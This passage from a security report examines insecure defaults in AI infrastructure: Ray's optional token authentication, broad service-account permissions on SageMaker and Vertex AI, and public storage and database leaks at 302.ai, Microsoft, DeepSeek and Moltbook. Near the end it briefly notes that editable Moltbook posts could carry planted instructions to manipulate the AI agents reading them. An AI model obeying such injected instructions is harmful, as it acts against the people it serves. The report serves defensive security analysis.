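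Lumelsky and Elbaz do not give a total number of victims. They report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet and acknowledge that some are honeypots. This figure is also hard to use as a measure of growth. They compare it with "a few thousand" exposed servers in their earlier research, but a caption in the same article describes the increase as tenfold, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000. The newer count comes from Shodan, while the March 2024 count of 315 hosts came from Censys, so the two are not comparable.

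Informing operators of the risk had not made Ray safe. Twenty months after ShadowRay made the news, attackers could still find large clusters that accepted jobs from anyone.

### An optional token, and a CVE for leaving it off

Anyscale announced authentication for Ray on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its second report. The work must have started earlier, since it affected every part of Ray. Saglam (2025) explains in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that all the machines in a cluster share a single secret string, called a token. Users' programs send the token with each request, and the machines send it when they contact one another. Ray drops any request that lacks it. The main exception is some communication between programs on the same machine.

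The feature arrived in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November. It was off by default, and an operator had to set RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token" to turn it on. Saglam had called it "opt-out", which would have meant it was on by default.

The release led to a new CVE the next day, CVE-2025-34351, for Ray's insecure default. VulnCheck's advisory credits Jonathan Leitschuh with reporting it. Anyscale had rejected the 2023 entry as irrelevant, but once a safe setting existed, it was harder to argue that the unsafe one was simply how Ray worked. The new entry records no objection from the company, only its plan to turn authentication on by default in a later release.

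OSV's entry *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) lists every version up to and including 2.52.0 as affected, but no later ones. The default did not change in the next release, and nine months later Anyscale still described authentication as opt-in. A scanner that checks version numbers against the list would therefore have passed later releases with the same insecure default.

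### A different flaw in the same software

In August 2026 another weakness in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, made the news. It is easy to confuse with the missing authentication, but it was a flaw in code that affected versions before 2.52.0. Attackers could get around the check Ray used to reject requests from web pages. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop and visited a malicious page could end up running the attacker's commands, even if Ray accepted connections only from that laptop. A firewall would not have stopped the request because it came from the developer's own browser.

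Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog, a list of weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, correctly describes upgrading as "the entire remediation" for this flaw, but an agency that met the deadline by installing 2.52.0 and changing nothing else still had a cluster without authentication.

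A token would have stopped the browser attack too, because a malicious page cannot read or guess it. The attack also weakens the original argument for relying on network isolation alone, since it began on a machine inside the boundary. By then Anyscale had changed its position. Saglam recommended enabling tokens everywhere, including on developers' own machines, and called isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other".

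### On by default, in two steps

Ray's developers planned the change of default in two steps, the first in version 2.59 and the second in 2.61. At the end of November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, was 2.60.1, so only the first step had been released.

| What the operator does | 2.52 until 2.59 | 2.59 and 2.60 | 2.61 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
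| Runs a script that starts its own local cluster | Authentication off unless set | On; Ray creates a token | On; Ray creates a token |
| Starts a head node on a machine that has a token | Off unless set | On | On |
| Starts a head node on a machine without a token | Off unless set | Off, with a warning | Head node does not start |
| Adds a worker node | Off unless set | Off unless set, even if the head node requires a token | On; worker needs the cluster's token |

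Ray 2.59 makes an exception for head nodes that an operator starts separately. When a script starts a local cluster, everything runs on one machine, so Ray can create a token without anyone noticing. Other machines usually join a separately started head node, and a token that exists only on that node would lock them out. According to Ray's documentation, if no token is available, the head node starts without authentication and logs a warning. The operator gets an error instead only if they explicitly asked for authentication.

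This leaves out many of the clusters that most need protection. The multi-machine clusters in the ShadowRay campaigns are much more like the second kind of installation than a script on a laptop. An automated setup may start a head node with nobody reading its logs, and then the warning has no effect.

The compromise can also prevent worker nodes from joining a cluster. Running a local script under Ray 2.59 leaves a token file on the machine. If the operator later starts a head node there, Ray finds the file and turns authentication on. Worker nodes ignore the file unless the operator also sets RAY_AUTH_MODE for them, so they fail to join, even on the same machine. An operator in a hurry could fix this by turning authentication off.

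Version 2.61 removes these differences and would make Ray's authentication secure by default. According to Ray's documentation for that release, a head node without a token will stop with an error before it starts anything. Operators can still run an open cluster by setting RAY_AUTH_MODE to "disabled" on every machine and client, but the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code.

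### What the change costs

Oligo reported in 2024 that Anyscale had postponed authentication because it was complex and might break existing installations. The instructions for Ray 2.61 show both problems. Every machine in a cluster needs the same token, as does every client (any other program or computer that sends work to the cluster). A client with a wrong or missing token cannot connect. Ray does not fall back to running without authentication when settings disagree, so a cluster will stop working properly if only some of its machines are configured. Ray's developers tell operators to arrange token distribution before they upgrade.

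How much work this takes depends on how the operator built the cluster. Ray's own launching tool will create a token and copy it to each machine, and its Kubernetes add-on also manages tokens automatically. Operators who start each machine themselves have to copy the token file by hand or write a script to do it. Those who run Ray inside Spark, another system for spreading work over many machines, must first place the token on all of Spark's machines. Programs that collect Ray's performance figures also need the token, unless the operator allows access to those figures without it.

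Disabling authentication can also cause problems for operators who follow Lumelsky and Elbaz's advice and check users' credentials at a proxy in front of the dashboard. Some proxies include a credential in each request they forward, and a Ray 2.61 cluster with authentication disabled will reject those requests. The operator then has to reconfigure the proxy or adopt tokens.

### What a token leaves open

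Both ShadowRay campaigns depended on submitting jobs without a credential, which token authentication prevents. It offers less protection against someone who has obtained the token. Ray's tokens do not expire, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. To replace it, the operator has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and update every client. Because all users share one token, Ray cannot use it to tell them apart or limit what each may do.

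Ray stores the token as unencrypted text, by default in a file in the user's home directory. Its developers advise operators to restrict access to that file and to avoid putting the token itself in an environment variable, a named value that other code on the machine may be able to read. In 2024, Oligo found many of the exposed credentials in such variables.

The token also travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so anyone who can observe the traffic can copy it. Ray's developers therefore still warn against exposing a cluster directly to the internet without encryption. Anyscale's concern from 2023 applies here, because an operator who sees a login prompt may assume the connection is private, when Ray has checked only that the caller knows the token.

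## Permissions that managed platforms grant automatically

The fourth choice on the furniture firm's list was which permissions to give its machine's service account. Anyone who takes over the machine can act as that account, so its permissions determine how much an intruder can reach after getting past the controls on who gets in, such as a listening address or a token like Ray's.

### How a workload gets its identity

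A workload, meaning any program that runs in the cloud, often has to read files from storage or call another service, and those services check who is asking. One way to answer is to store a key next to the program. Keys for Google's service accounts never expire by default, according to Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage*, so a stolen key works until somebody revokes it. Cloud platforms also offer a method that needs no stored key:

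1. When someone creates a machine, notebook or agent, the platform attaches a service account to it.
2. When the program needs access to something, it sends a request to the metadata service, an internal address that answers only from inside the machine.
3. The metadata service returns a temporary credential, or token, for the attached account.
4. The program sends the token with its requests, and each service checks what the account may do.

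On Google Cloud, a token lasts at most an hour by default, and an administrator can raise the limit to 12 hours.

This is safer than a stored key, but the metadata service gives the same token to the owner's code, to a downloaded package with malicious code hidden in it, and to an intruder who can run commands on the machine. The credential collector that Hammouchi and Lenzini caught in their decoy was built to use the machine's cloud identity in this way. The one-hour limit helps only after the intruder loses access to the machine, because until then they can request another token.

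A workload's permissions are also separate from those of the person who created it, as Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains. Someone with few permissions can therefore gain more by taking control of a workload that has many. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the workload uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The usual safeguard is to require a separate permission to attach an identity to a workload. Amazon calls this permission PassRole, and Google grants it through the Service Account User role.

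### Root access on SageMaker notebooks

An Amazon SageMaker notebook instance is a rented machine that runs Jupyter, a browser-based tool for writing and running code. By default, everyone who logs in to one has root access. Many users need root access to install software, according to AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance*. AWS (2019) added an option to turn root access off but left it on by default.

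Amazon also offers AWS Config, which checks a customer's settings against a set of rules. One rule, *sagemaker-notebook-instance-root-access-check*, marks every notebook instance with root access as non-compliant. Amazon grants root access by default, so an instance that keeps the default setting fails this check.

Turning off root access restricts users only on the machine itself. The execution role determines what the notebook can reach in the rest of the customer's account. On AWS, a role is an identity that a workload takes on, and documents called policies list what the role may do. A notebook user without root access can still run code with the execution role's permissions.

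Setup scripts, which AWS calls lifecycle configurations, are another gap. They always run as root, even on notebooks whose users don't have root access, and they have all the permissions of the execution role. AWS advises customers to let only trusted administrators change them.

### The roles that AWS created during setup

SageMaker's quick setup creates an execution role for the customer. In 2024, the policies it attached to this role included AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) examines. Customers can keep teams apart by dividing SageMaker into domains, which are workspaces with their own users and roles. The policy undermined this separation because it let a notebook in one domain start a new notebook under another domain's role, and so reach the other team's data and models. Starting a notebook under a role normally requires the PassRole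 permission for that role, but the policy granted this permission for every role that SageMaker can use.

The same policy allowed changes to any Cognito user pool in the account. These pools are directories of the people who log in to a customer's applications. SageMaker legitimately creates a pool when a customer recruits people to label data, but the policy also covered pools that had nothing to do with SageMaker, so someone in control of a notebook could add a user to an unrelated application.

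*Shadow Roles*, by the cloud security software company Aqua Security, reports that the quick-setup role could read and write files in every bucket in the account. (A bucket is a named container for files in S3, Amazon's storage service.) The default roles for Glue and EMR, two Amazon data-processing services, had a policy that granted full access to S3. Ray attached the same policy to the role it creates when an operator launches it on AWS.

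An intruder with write access to every bucket can change what other Amazon services do, as well as the data in the buckets, because those services store their working files there. Glue stores the scripts it runs in buckets, and CloudFormation stores the templates it uses to build cloud resources. If an intruder overwrites these files, the services act on the altered versions with their own permissions.

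Aqua's researchers demonstrated this by preparing a model for Hugging Face, a public library of models, and including a code file that SageMaker runs automatically when it loads the model. In their test, the code altered the scripts in every Glue bucket in the account, so that Glue would leak its credentials the next time it ran one of those scripts. Turning off the setting trust_remote_code does not prevent this, because it controls a different piece of software.

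They also described a way to gain administrator rights, but it required someone with enough authority to deploy a template that the intruder had altered. It is therefore less certain to work than the first demonstration, though privileged users often deploy such templates.

AWS narrowed SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup and restricted the roles for Glue and EMR. It also changed the Lightsail documentation, in which it had told some users of the simplified hosting service to grant full storage access. AWS told Aqua that SageMaker, Glue and EMR were "operating as expected", but also that the new policies had resolved the issue. Ray's developers had not replied when Aqua published.

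The new defaults apply only to new roles. AWS emailed affected customers that they had to narrow their existing roles themselves, and Aqua does not report how many did. A customer who missed the email may still have a notebook that can write to every bucket.

### Google's default accounts

On Google Cloud, notebooks and AI agents have different default identities. A Vertex AI notebook can run as the default Compute Engine service account, which Google creates for rented machines in general. In many organisations this account has the Editor role on the customer's project, which is Google's unit for grouping resources. A Google Cloud role is a list of permissions, unlike an AWS role, which is an identity. Editor lets the account create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services. Google grants it automatically unless a policy prevents this, but also tells customers not to give Editor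 to any identity in production, "including default service accounts".

A deployed agent runs by default as a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* identifies it as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, and all agents that use the default share it. Its role is narrower than Editor but still lets it list and read every file in the project's buckets. It can also read, change and delete the stored sessions and memories of the project's agents, and delete the endpoints through which other programs call the project's models.

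If a furniture firm ran one agent to look up deliveries and another to draft contracts, code in either agent could read the other's conversations and all the firm's stored files.

### What the default agent identity could read

In *Double Agents* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested what this account could access. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that obtained the service agent's token from the metadata service and passed it to them. They could then use the token from outside the agent to read everything in the storage buckets of the customer's project.

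The token also gave them access to parts of Google's own systems. They downloaded container images from private repositories that hold the software behind Google's agent service, and found other images listed there that they hadn't known about. Google's systems refused the same requests from an ordinary customer account, which confirms that the access came from the service agent's permissions. The researchers also read deployment files in the tenant project, which Google runs for each deployed instance. One file named a restricted Google bucket, but the token did not give them access to that bucket.

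Google's tokens are also limited by scopes, which list the Google services that a token may be used with. The agent's default scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. These scopes alone gave no access to anyone's mail, because the account also needed permissions that it did not have by default. But if an administrator granted those permissions by mistake, the scopes would not limit the damage.

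Unit 42 deployed the malicious agent itself, so the study shows how much such an agent could reach but doesn't measure how often attackers plant one. A company could deploy a useful-looking agent that an attacker wrote, or the attacker could be an employee who is allowed to deploy agents but not to read the payroll files. To get the same access just by chatting with an agent, an attacker would generally need the agent to have a tool that can run code or fetch internal addresses.

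After Unit 42 reported the findings, Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers create their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. An earlier version of Google Cloud's setup instructions had agents run as the service agent and explained how to give it more permissions. The current version offers alternatives, but the service agent is still the default, and Google Cloud still lists read access to storage among its permissions. According to the role's description, permission to create an agent "implies read access to the GCS objects of the consumer project", meaning the files in the customer's buckets.

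The clearer documentation helps customers who read it before they deploy an agent. For everyone else, the risk is the same as before.

### "Working as intended"

Researchers at XM Cyber, another security company, found two ways for users with limited permissions to gain more. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), which made the findings public, quotes Google's reply that the services were "working as intended". Google had also forwarded the researchers' report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google's reply is partly defensible for the first finding, but not for the second.

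The first concerns the same service agent that Unit 42 tested. A user with permission to update an agent can add code that obtains the service agent's token. The token lets the user read the project's files and its agents' conversations, even if the user has no storage permissions.

Google's position is reasonable, because anyone who can change a program's code can generally use the program's permissions. However, Google's default lacks a safeguard that applies to other accounts. To deploy an agent with a custom service account, a user must have the Service Account User role for that account, but Google Cloud's instructions include no such requirement for the default service agent. An administrator who lets a colleague update agents may not realise that this also lets the colleague read all the project's files.

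The second finding involves Ray clusters that Google hosts on Vertex AI. Users with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, could use Google's console to open a command line with root access on the cluster's head node. From there, they could obtain a token for the node's service agent and use it to read and write data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. The token's scopes blocked the service agent's most dangerous permissions, such as issuing credentials for other accounts.

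An administrator might give an auditor the Viewer role, expecting it to be read-only, but here it led to root access and the ability to overwrite data. Every component may have worked as Google designed it, but the combination gave users powers that no administrator had knowingly granted. Shparaga and Hasson report no attacks on real customers, and their company sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but the behaviour is still unreasonable as a default.

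They advised removing the permissions involved from anyone who doesn't need access to the cluster's machines. Google's ready-made Viewer role includes these permissions, so customers can remove them only by replacing that role with one of their own.

### A narrower identity that customers have to request

Google also lets customers give each agent its own identity, which it recommends over the shared account. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, such an agent can initially write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. It can't read files in storage until the customer grants access.

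Google also ties each token to a certificate on the system where the agent runs, so a stolen token doesn't work elsewhere. This would have defeated Unit 42's method of taking a token out of the agent. Malicious code could still use the token from inside the agent, but it could read much less. Customers can switch off the protection if their agents need to share tokens, which Google strongly discourages.

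But the customer has to request this identity when creating the agent. Otherwise the agent gets the shared account, which has access to all the project's files, so Google's default differs from its own recommendation. One reason may be that the feature is new, since Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still labels it a preview.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry, starts with narrower permissions. Each Foundry project has a managed identity, a service account that the platform maintains. This identity needs the Foundry User role, which Microsoft describes as the least privileged of Foundry's roles. The role allows work inside Foundry, such as building agents and using models. Foundry assigns it automatically if the person creating the project is allowed to assign roles. Otherwise, an administrator has to assign it.

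The role doesn't cover the customer's other data. If an agent needs files from a new storage account, someone has to give Foundry read access to it. Agents that run on Microsoft's servers also need permission to fetch container images and read logs. Microsoft lists a separate role for each, limited to a particular registry or log workspace.

Foundry's older hubs, which group several projects under shared settings, come with broader permissions. Microsoft automatically makes a hub's creator its owner and gives the hub's managed identity the Azure AI Administrator role, which Microsoft describes as the minimum the identity needs.

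These role-based limits apply only to people and programs that authenticate through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Foundry can also accept a key, and anyone with the key has full access, whatever their role. Microsoft recommends Entra ID for this reason.

A sample in Microsoft's own documentation shows how easily a customer could overlook the problem. It defines a custom role that is supposed to allow someone only to build agents, but the role's permissions include viewing the account's keys. Someone with that role could presumably use a key to get around the role's limits, unless the organisation had disabled keys.

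Unit 42, XM Cyber and Aqua did not test Foundry in these studies. Microsoft's defaults look safer, but the comparison relies on Microsoft's own description of them.

| Workload | Default identity | What it can reach by default | Narrower option |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker quick setup | Execution role that AWS creates | Buckets created during setup; every bucket if the role predates AWS's change | Customer edits the role |
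| Vertex AI notebook | Default Compute Engine account | Most services in the project, if the account has the Editor role | Customer supplies a dedicated account |
| Vertex AI agent | Service agent shared by the project's agents | All files in the project's storage; all agents' sessions and memories | Identity for each agent, or a custom account |
| Foundry project | Managed identity with the Foundry User role | Models, agents and other features within Foundry | Already narrow; customer adds access as needed |

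### How many organisations keep these defaults

The *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* from Tenable, which sells software for finding risky cloud settings, found that 91% of organisations that had set up Amazon SageMaker had at least one notebook instance with root access. Among organisations that had set up Google's Vertex AI notebooks, 77% had at least one that used the default Compute Engine account.

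These percentages count organisations, not notebooks, so a company with 200 notebooks is in the 91% even if it has turned off root access on 199 of them. The percentages also exclude organisations that don't use the products. Tenable found that 25% of AWS users had configured SageMaker and 20% of Google Cloud users had configured the Vertex AI notebook service. If the figures share the same base, about 23% of all AWS users had at least one notebook with root access (0.25 × 0.91), and about 15% of all Google Cloud users had at least one notebook with the default account (0.20 × 0.77).

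Tenable's summary of the report gives no sample size or period, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The data may also come largely from Tenable's own customers, who could be more careful than average or could have bought the product because they had problems. Tenable calls the default Google account "overprivileged", and its commercial interest is a reason to treat that word with caution. The 77% figure counts notebooks that use the account, whether or not it still has the Editor role.

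The figures indicate that nearly every organisation using SageMaker notebooks had left root access enabled on at least one of them. Some will have done so deliberately because their data scientists install software, but the percentage doesn't measure how many.

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles that Amazon's AI services could take on and that carried seriously excessive permissions. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 91% because it covers permissions across an account rather than root access on individual machines. The newer measure is more informative about the damage an intruder could do, but neither of Tenable's summaries gives an earlier figure on the same basis, so it can't show a trend.

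### Google's security baseline

Google has changed the default for its Compute Engine account, but only for newer customers. When a company starts using Google Cloud, Google creates an organisation resource, which sits above all the company's projects and can impose rules on them. *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* (De Burgh and Kapoor, 2024) announced in March 2024 that new organisations would start with a set of security rules in force. The rules apply to all organisations created since 3 May 2024, and to some created in the preceding three months.

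One rule stops default service accounts from automatically receiving the Editor role. As Google Cloud lists them, the others:

- prevent users from creating long-lived keys for service accounts
- prevent users from uploading such keys
- limit access to accounts that belong to the organisation
- limit who can receive Google's security and billing notices
- restrict a way of forwarding outside traffic to machines
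- require each storage bucket to use a single system of permissions

The traffic rule was not in the March announcement, so Google appears to have added it later.

This baseline is close to secure by default, and customers can opt out of individual rules. De Burgh and Kapoor suggest making exceptions as narrow as possible, such as exempting a single project with a program that can authenticate only with a key. An administrator can also delete a rule for the whole organisation with one command.

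Google left existing organisations' settings unchanged. It did not explain why in the announcement, but removing the Editor role could break systems that depend on it. De Burgh and Kapoor note that several of Google's managed services, including its Kubernetes service, rely on the default Compute Engine account. A program that had been using the account to write files might fail, and the customer would not know which permission it had needed. Ray's developers faced a similar problem when they turned on authentication, and chose to change the default in stages for everyone. Google's approach avoids disruption, but customers who joined before 2024 keep the riskier setting until they change it themselves.

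Google's rules on service accounts are not retroactive, so turning on the rule in an older organisation only stops Google from granting Editor to default accounts created from then on. Accounts that already have the role keep it. The administrator has to find those accounts, work out which permissions their programs use, and replace Editor with a narrower role. The baseline rule also doesn't stop a colleague from granting Editor by hand later. Google has a newer rule that blocks both automatic and manual grants, but it isn't on the list of rules that new organisations receive.

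The baseline does not cover some new customers. Google creates an organisation for companies with their own internet domain. If the furniture firm's employee signed up with a personal email address, her project might have no organisation above it, and the baseline would not apply.

The baseline also does not prevent the attacks that Unit 42 and XM Cyber reported, because those attacks used service agents, which have their own specialised roles and do not need the Editor role.

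### Separation between customers

Managed AI platforms run many customers' models on shared equipment. A customer's permission settings control only what its own workloads can do, so the provider has to keep other customers out. This is harder for AI hosting than for many other services because customers upload models and agents that can contain code, which the provider runs on its own machines.

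In 2024 the security company Wiz demonstrated the risk on two services that host AI models. On Hugging Face, its researchers uploaded a model with hidden code. When the service ran the model, the code obtained the underlying machine's identity from the metadata service, which the researchers used to gain wider access to a cluster that also served other customers. On Replicate, they found they could tamper with a shared queue that carried customers' requests and the models' answers. Both companies fixed the weaknesses after Wiz reported them, so the studies show how separation between customers can fail but do not describe the services' present state.

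Unit 42's work on Vertex AI is a more recent but less serious example. The researchers reached Google's private software and files in a tenant project, but do not report reaching another customer's data. They also found the agent's code stored in pickle, a Python format whose files can run commands when opened. Someone who altered such a file could take control of the agent, but Unit 42 did not test whether this was possible.

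The ability to change the container images that Google uses to run agents would have been a greater danger, since altered images could have carried an attacker's code to other customers. Unit 42 raised this with Google, which replied that controls prevent the service agent from altering production images and that nobody can override them. Customers cannot verify this themselves. They can inspect and narrow the permissions of their own service accounts, but they have no setting to strengthen the separation between one customer's agents and another's.

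## Storage and databases behind AI services

A provider that isolates its customers from one another may still be unable to protect data that a customer has opened to everyone. The fifth choice on the furniture firm's list was who may read its stored delivery records. If the firm lets anyone read them, they can leak without anyone breaking into the model server or taking over a service account.

### What an AI service stores

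AI services store training data, model files and conversations, often in different products. Training data can be anything from public photographs to a company's private emails. Model files hold the numbers a model learned in training. Conversations include whatever users typed, and the service's logs often contain copies of them.

Reference documents, such as the furniture firm's delivery records, often go into a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. The database usually keeps the original text too, so anyone who can read the database can read the documents. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports that in 2024 the security company Legit Security found hundreds of model servers and vector databases leaking emails, financial records and API keys. Most of the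 affected servers have since been secured.

Stored data usually leaks in one of three ways:

- A bucket lets anyone read its files.
- A sharing link opens more than its creator meant to share.
- A database answers queries from strangers.

### Public buckets

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported a public storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. The bucket was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nearly all of that volume was images, video and audio. The more than 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but some contained dates of birth and home addresses. About 26,000 ZIP archives also held conversations, along with the files users had attached.

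Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The chatbot's users may never have heard of 302.ai and had no way to check its storage settings.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the files. They could not tell how the bucket had become public, but thought an accident was likely. Azure keeps new storage containers private until somebody allows anonymous access, so someone probably overrode a safe default. Outsiders can't work out how long the files were public without knowing when that happened.

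Researchers who find open storage often cannot establish how long it has been open, who manages it or whether anyone else has found it. Fowler (2025), in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, could not establish any of these facts about storage holding 1,099,985 images and videos from an image generator called MagicEdit. Anyone with a web browser could view the files, and Fowler noted that only an internal investigation could identify other visitors. MagicEdit's privacy policy said it would not save users' faces to the cloud, but Fowler's sample appeared to include unaltered photographs of real people.

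TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* reports that an AI video app left 8.27 million media files in an open Google Cloud bucket, including nearly two million photos and videos that users had uploaded.

### How Amazon blocks public buckets

Amazon's buckets "have always been private by default", as AWS (2022) puts it, and the owner must authorise any access from outside the account. The owner can do this with a bucket policy, which sets rules for the whole bucket, or with an access control list (ACL), an older method that can also apply to a single file. A mistake in either could make files public.

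In 2018, Amazon introduced Block Public Access, four settings that override permissions that mistakenly make stored data public. Two apply to policies and two to access control lists (ACLs). In each pair, one setting rejects new permissions that would allow public access, and the other stops existing ones from working.

At first, Amazon blocked public access by default only for buckets created through its web console, not for those created by scripts or other programs. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the block would apply by default to every new bucket, and that access control lists (ACLs) would be off by default as well. The change began on 5 April 2023 and had reached all of Amazon's regions by the end of the month, according to AWS (2023). Existing buckets kept their settings.

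An operator who wants to publish files from a new bucket now has to take at least two deliberate steps:

1. Turn off the relevant parts of the block, which requires a specific permission. If the company also has a block on its whole account or organisation, someone has to relax that too, because Amazon applies the strictest combination.
2. Grant public access with a bucket policy, or turn ACLs back on and use one of those.

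The new default is secure because one badly written policy can no longer make a new bucket public. However, customers who publish files on purpose might need to update their automation scripts, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets*.

S3 Browser's *How to Configure Amazon S3 Block Public Access for a Bucket* explains that blocking public access does not delete a bucket's existing policies or ACLs. A forgotten public permission can therefore remain inactive for years and start working again when somebody removes the block to share one file.

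Some Amazon buckets are still public. In November 2026, Ofonagoro reported one that contained police interview transcripts and body-camera footage (*Tigerfish Exposed Police Transcripts in a Public S3 Bucket*). Such a bucket may be older than the 2023 default, or its owner may have turned off the block on public access.

### Tenable's figures for Bedrock buckets

Tenable's 2025 report, as quoted in AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures*, found that 14.3% of organisations that had set up buckets for Amazon Bedrock training data had at least one without Block Public Access. Among organisations that had configured Bedrock, 5% had at least one "overly-permissive" training bucket.

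Tenable's summary words the first finding as organisations that "do not explicitly block public access", which readers could easily take to mean that 14% had a public bucket. But a bucket becomes public only if the block is off and something also grants access to everyone:

| Block Public Access | Policy or ACL that admits everyone | Who can read the files |
|---|---|---|
| On | No | Those the owner has authorised |
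| On | Yes | Those the owner has authorised; the public permission has no effect |
| Off | No | Those the owner has authorised |
| Off | Yes | Anyone |

The 14.3% includes every organisation with the block off on at least one bucket, even if no setting makes that bucket public. Such a bucket may be private today, but a later mistake could expose it unless a block covers the whole account. Tenable does not make clear whether it checked for account-wide blocks.

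The 5% figure comes closer to measuring real danger, but "overly permissive" doesn't necessarily mean public either. A bucket that lets every employee alter the training data would fit the description. Tenable's main concern is that someone could tamper with that data and change how the model behaves.

The data came from systems that Tenable's products scanned between December 2022 and November 2024. That period began before Amazon changed its default, and the change never applied to older buckets, so the figures can't show how many customers had turned the block off. Like the notebook figures, they are counts of organisations, not buckets.

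### A link to a whole storage account

A sharing link can give access to private storage without changing the storage's settings. In 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download the files from Azure. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed permission whose creator chooses what it covers, what the holder may do and when it expires.

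Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes a shared link that was too permissive. It covered the entire storage account, gave full control when users only needed to download files, and was valid until 2051. Anyone who had the link could read 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

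A stranger could also have changed or deleted files. The models used a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have hidden code in them and gained access to the computers of people who downloaded them from a source that looked trustworthy.

The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, someone extended it by thirty years. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, so the data was open for almost three years.

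The storage account was private, so in this case the researchers overrode a safe default. But administrators had little chance to notice, because this type of link was created on the user's own computer, Azure kept no record of it, and the account still looked private. The links had no maximum lifetime. To cancel one, an administrator had to replace the key that signed it, which also cancelled every other link signed with that key. For temporary sharing, Wiz recommended a different type of SAS link that is tied to a user's identity and lasts at most seven days.

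Microsoft told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that no customer data had been exposed and that "no other internal services were put at risk". Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim unless those passwords no longer worked. The statement also doesn't settle whether an outsider had copied the employees' files.

Chatbot makers also decide who can find the pages created by their sharing links. Fortune (2025) reported that when users of xAI's chatbot Grok pressed "share", it put the conversation on a web page open to search engines, seemingly without the users' knowledge. At least one of these conversations included a password. This default was unsafe because someone who wanted to send a chat to one friend also made it searchable by everyone. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing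 API Keys* (2026) reported that shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude appeared in search results in July 2026, some of them containing API keys and résumés.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could query one of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's databases without a password. The database ran on ClickHouse, software for analysing large amounts of data, and held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API keys in plain text. A visitor also had full control of the database and, depending on its configuration, might have been able to read other files on the server.

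DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The logs went back to 6 January, and Wiz published its findings at the end of the month. If the database went online when its logs began, it was open for a little over three weeks at most. Wiz checked only what the database contained and did not report any theft.

Wiz did not explain how the database came to be open. DeepSeek's staff may have removed a restriction or installed the software in a way that never had one, so it is unclear whether the default was safe.

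### Moltbook's missing row-level rules

A year later, Wiz investigated Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had attracted much attention within days. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases built on the open-source system PostgreSQL.

Supabase gives each database a web interface called the Data API, which lets a page in a visitor's browser fetch data directly. The page contains a key that any visitor can find. This is intentional, because the key is supposed to identify the project without opening its data. Supabase's *Securing your API* describes the two layers of permissions that protect the data:

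- *Grants* determine whether a category of user, such as visitors who haven't logged in, can use a table at all.
- *Row-level security* determines which rows those users can read or change. A rule might let people see only their own messages.

If a table has a grant for visitors but no row-level security, every visitor can use every row.

In January 2026, Supabase automatically gave visitors permission to read, add, change and delete rows in each new table in a project's main area. Row-level security could block this access, but it was not on by default for every table. Supabase (2026) explained three weeks before the Moltbook incident that tables created in its dashboard had row-level security on by default. For tables created with other tools, developers had to turn it on themselves or set up a function that did so automatically. Supabase sent email alerts about tables without it.

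Moltbook's tables had no row-level security. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, this opened about 4.75 million records to anyone with the key from the website. They included:

- login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which would have let an attacker take over any account
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys

Visitors could also edit any post, which Wiz confirmed by altering one. This was especially risky on Moltbook because other agents read the posts, so an attacker could have manipulated them by planting instructions in a post.

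Wiz reported the missing rules at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Moltbook secured some tables within an hour and a half, and then the private messages. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found three more open tables, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, less than three hours after the report. Wiz does not say when the exposure began, but the site had been popular for only a few days.

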